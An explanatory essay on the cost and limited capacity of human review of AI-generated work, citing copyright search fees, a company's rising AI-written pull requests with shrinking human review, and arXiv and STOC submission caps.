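Using a model to write a draft quickly doesn't reduce the cost of searching it for copied material. In the sample record for the cheese shop's brochure, the infringement review took three hours and the accuracy review took 50 minutes. If the lawyer charged $400 an hour, the infringement review would cost $1,200, not including any fee for the illustrator.

Most of that money pays for judgement, since anyone can search the US, UK and EU trade mark registers online for free. The US Copyright Office does charge for searching its records, and in 2020 it set the fee at $200 an hour with a two-hour minimum. For $400, the shop would learn who registered a particular picture book and when, but not whether a book it doesn't know about contains a similar mouse.

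Only the extra cost of clearing AI work should count against AI. A lawyer has to check the shop's slogan for trade mark conflicts regardless of who wrote it. But many businesses would skip the infringement search for a mouse drawn by a human illustrator, because she could tell the shop which references she used and promise in the contract that the drawing is her own. If she charged $600 and the search on an AI-generated mouse took two hours of the lawyer's time, or $800, hiring her would be $200 cheaper than using the free picture.

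The cost of review depends more on the number of different pictures than on the number of copies. An $800 search adds eight cents to each of 10,000 brochures that use the same picture of a mouse. If the shop instead generated 200 different pictures for its website, searching each one as thoroughly would cost $160,000.

### More drafts than reviewers can read

Even an organisation that can afford review may not have enough reviewers. An expert who spends six hours a day on review and 20 minutes on each output can cover 18 outputs, which is 9% of the total if the organisation produces 200 a day. Reviewing all 200 would take 12 such experts, and a single expert would have only 108 seconds for each.

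If the expert picks 18 outputs at random and catches 70% of their errors, the review removes about 6% of the day's errors. If the expert instead uses triage to pick 18 outputs that contain half the errors, the same catch rate removes 35%. Having a second expert review each output would catch more of its errors but reduce the number of outputs reviewed, so it makes sense only when a few outputs account for most of the risk.

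*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company as its output grew beyond what its reviewers could handle. It analyses 196,212 pull requests, or proposed code changes, by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests each completed.

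| | Before the increase | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests at the company rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61. Most of the added human reviews were approvals without a comment. Pull requests that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32% of the total. Because the total also tripled, their number grew roughly ninefold.

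Yet the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise. Much of the human review may have been unnecessary, or the AI reviewers may have caught the same errors. But reversals are a crude measure of quality. A developer can fix a defect without undoing the original change, and some defects go unnoticed for years. Code copied in breach of its licence usually works, so developers would have no technical reason to remove it. He and colleagues treat the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out other drawbacks.

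The developers' spending on Claude Code, an AI coding tool, rose from $42 per person in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. These figures exclude reviewers' time. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval, after adjustment for author, month and size. He et al. recommend that companies set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes can skip human review.

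### Rationing reviewers' time

Organisations that can't hire more reviewers can limit what people send them. arXiv, a free online archive where researchers post papers before peer review, relies on volunteer moderators. Its monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that the September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

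Since 1 October, arXiv has limited each researcher to submitting two papers a month and having three under consideration at once. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and procedures. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement reported by Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors was taking a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. As a result, other people's papers could wait days or weeks.

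Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). They might have risen further without the cap, but a limit per person can't stop the total from growing when more people submit. The cap also applies regardless of quality, so one author can submit two bad papers while another has to delay a good third. Avasthi (2026) objects that the policy sets the pace of science by how much time volunteers have, and notes that even rejected papers count towards the limit.

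STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, shifts some of the work to authors. Its last two editions had about 800 submissions each. For 2027 the organisers limited each author to five papers. They predicted in *Explaining the New Policies* that without such rules there would be 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more. The STOC list of submissions contains 1,665. That is about 17 papers for each of the 99 programme committee members, before counting the second and third opinions a paper may need.

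STOC's *Call for Papers* allows authors to use AI but requires them to put their names on their papers, make the papers public and record a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work. Publication lets reviewers use AI tools without breaching confidentiality. Authors must also submit each paper to arXiv first, which adds to the load on arXiv's moderators.

Watching every video once would take between 555 and 833 hours. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* therefore make watching optional, but let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. This is a quick way to identify authors who don't understand what a model wrote for them, but a poor test of whether the proof is correct, since the quality of a talk also depends on the speaker's skill and nerves.

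A publisher could use the same idea without the video. The employee who prompts the model could attach the passage that supports each claim and list any reference images. A reviewer who no longer has to look for these might finish each output in 10 minutes instead of 20 and cover 36 a day. The reviewer would still have to search for omissions and for sources the employee didn't know about.

### What time studies leave out

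The figure of 18 outputs a day holds only if the expert reads the last one as carefully as the first. A ten-minute break every hour would reduce it to 15, which may be worthwhile if tired reviewers miss more errors.

False alarms raise the share of drafts that someone redoes. In the cheese report example, 30% of drafts needed redoing. If the economist also rejected one in ten of the sound drafts, q would rise to 37% and the average saving would fall from two hours to one hour and 39 minutes.

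Review can also weaken the skill it depends on. He and colleagues cite research showing that experienced developers are still best able to evaluate and debug AI-written code, and that sustained reliance on AI can erode such skills. A junior analyst who only corrects drafts may never learn to write a report, and so may not notice what is missing from one. An organisation could have its staff do one job in ten without AI. In the cheese example, this would add an average of 12 minutes per report and provide an up-to-date measure of how long the work takes without AI.

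Some reviews exist mainly to provide someone to blame. The reviewer signs every output but has no time to read it, as with some of the local lawyers who co-signed briefs containing fake citations. Such a review costs little in wages, but it can lead colleagues to check less because they assume someone else already has. A manager can test for this problem by asking what the reviewer has changed or stopped in the past month, and by planting a few errors. If the reviewer catches none, the organisation should give the reviewer more time or, where no rule requires the signature, drop it.

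Time studies also leave out benefits of using AI. Patwardhan and colleagues did not count the time needed to review a human expert's work, although many organisations check that too. If a colleague needed an hour to check the economist's own report, writing and checking it would take six hours. Using AI would take an average of 3.3 hours, including the same check on any report she had to redo, so the saving would rise from two hours to 2.7.

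Finishing earlier can be worth more than the wages saved. The study of drug applications argues for AI on the grounds of speed and a more consistent style, not lower labour costs. A company that files an application a month sooner may be able to start its trial a month sooner, even if its experts work just as many hours.

Programmers also learn about their colleagues' code by reviewing it, and a company that hands the job to AI loses some of that learning. Recorded corrections can save time on later reviews. Once the economist has struck out the Gouda figure and recorded why, the next reviewer doesn't have to repeat her research. If a file of such corrections cut the average review from 1.5 hours to one, AI would save 2.5 hours per report instead of two. The file would help less with checks for copying, because each new picture needs its own search.
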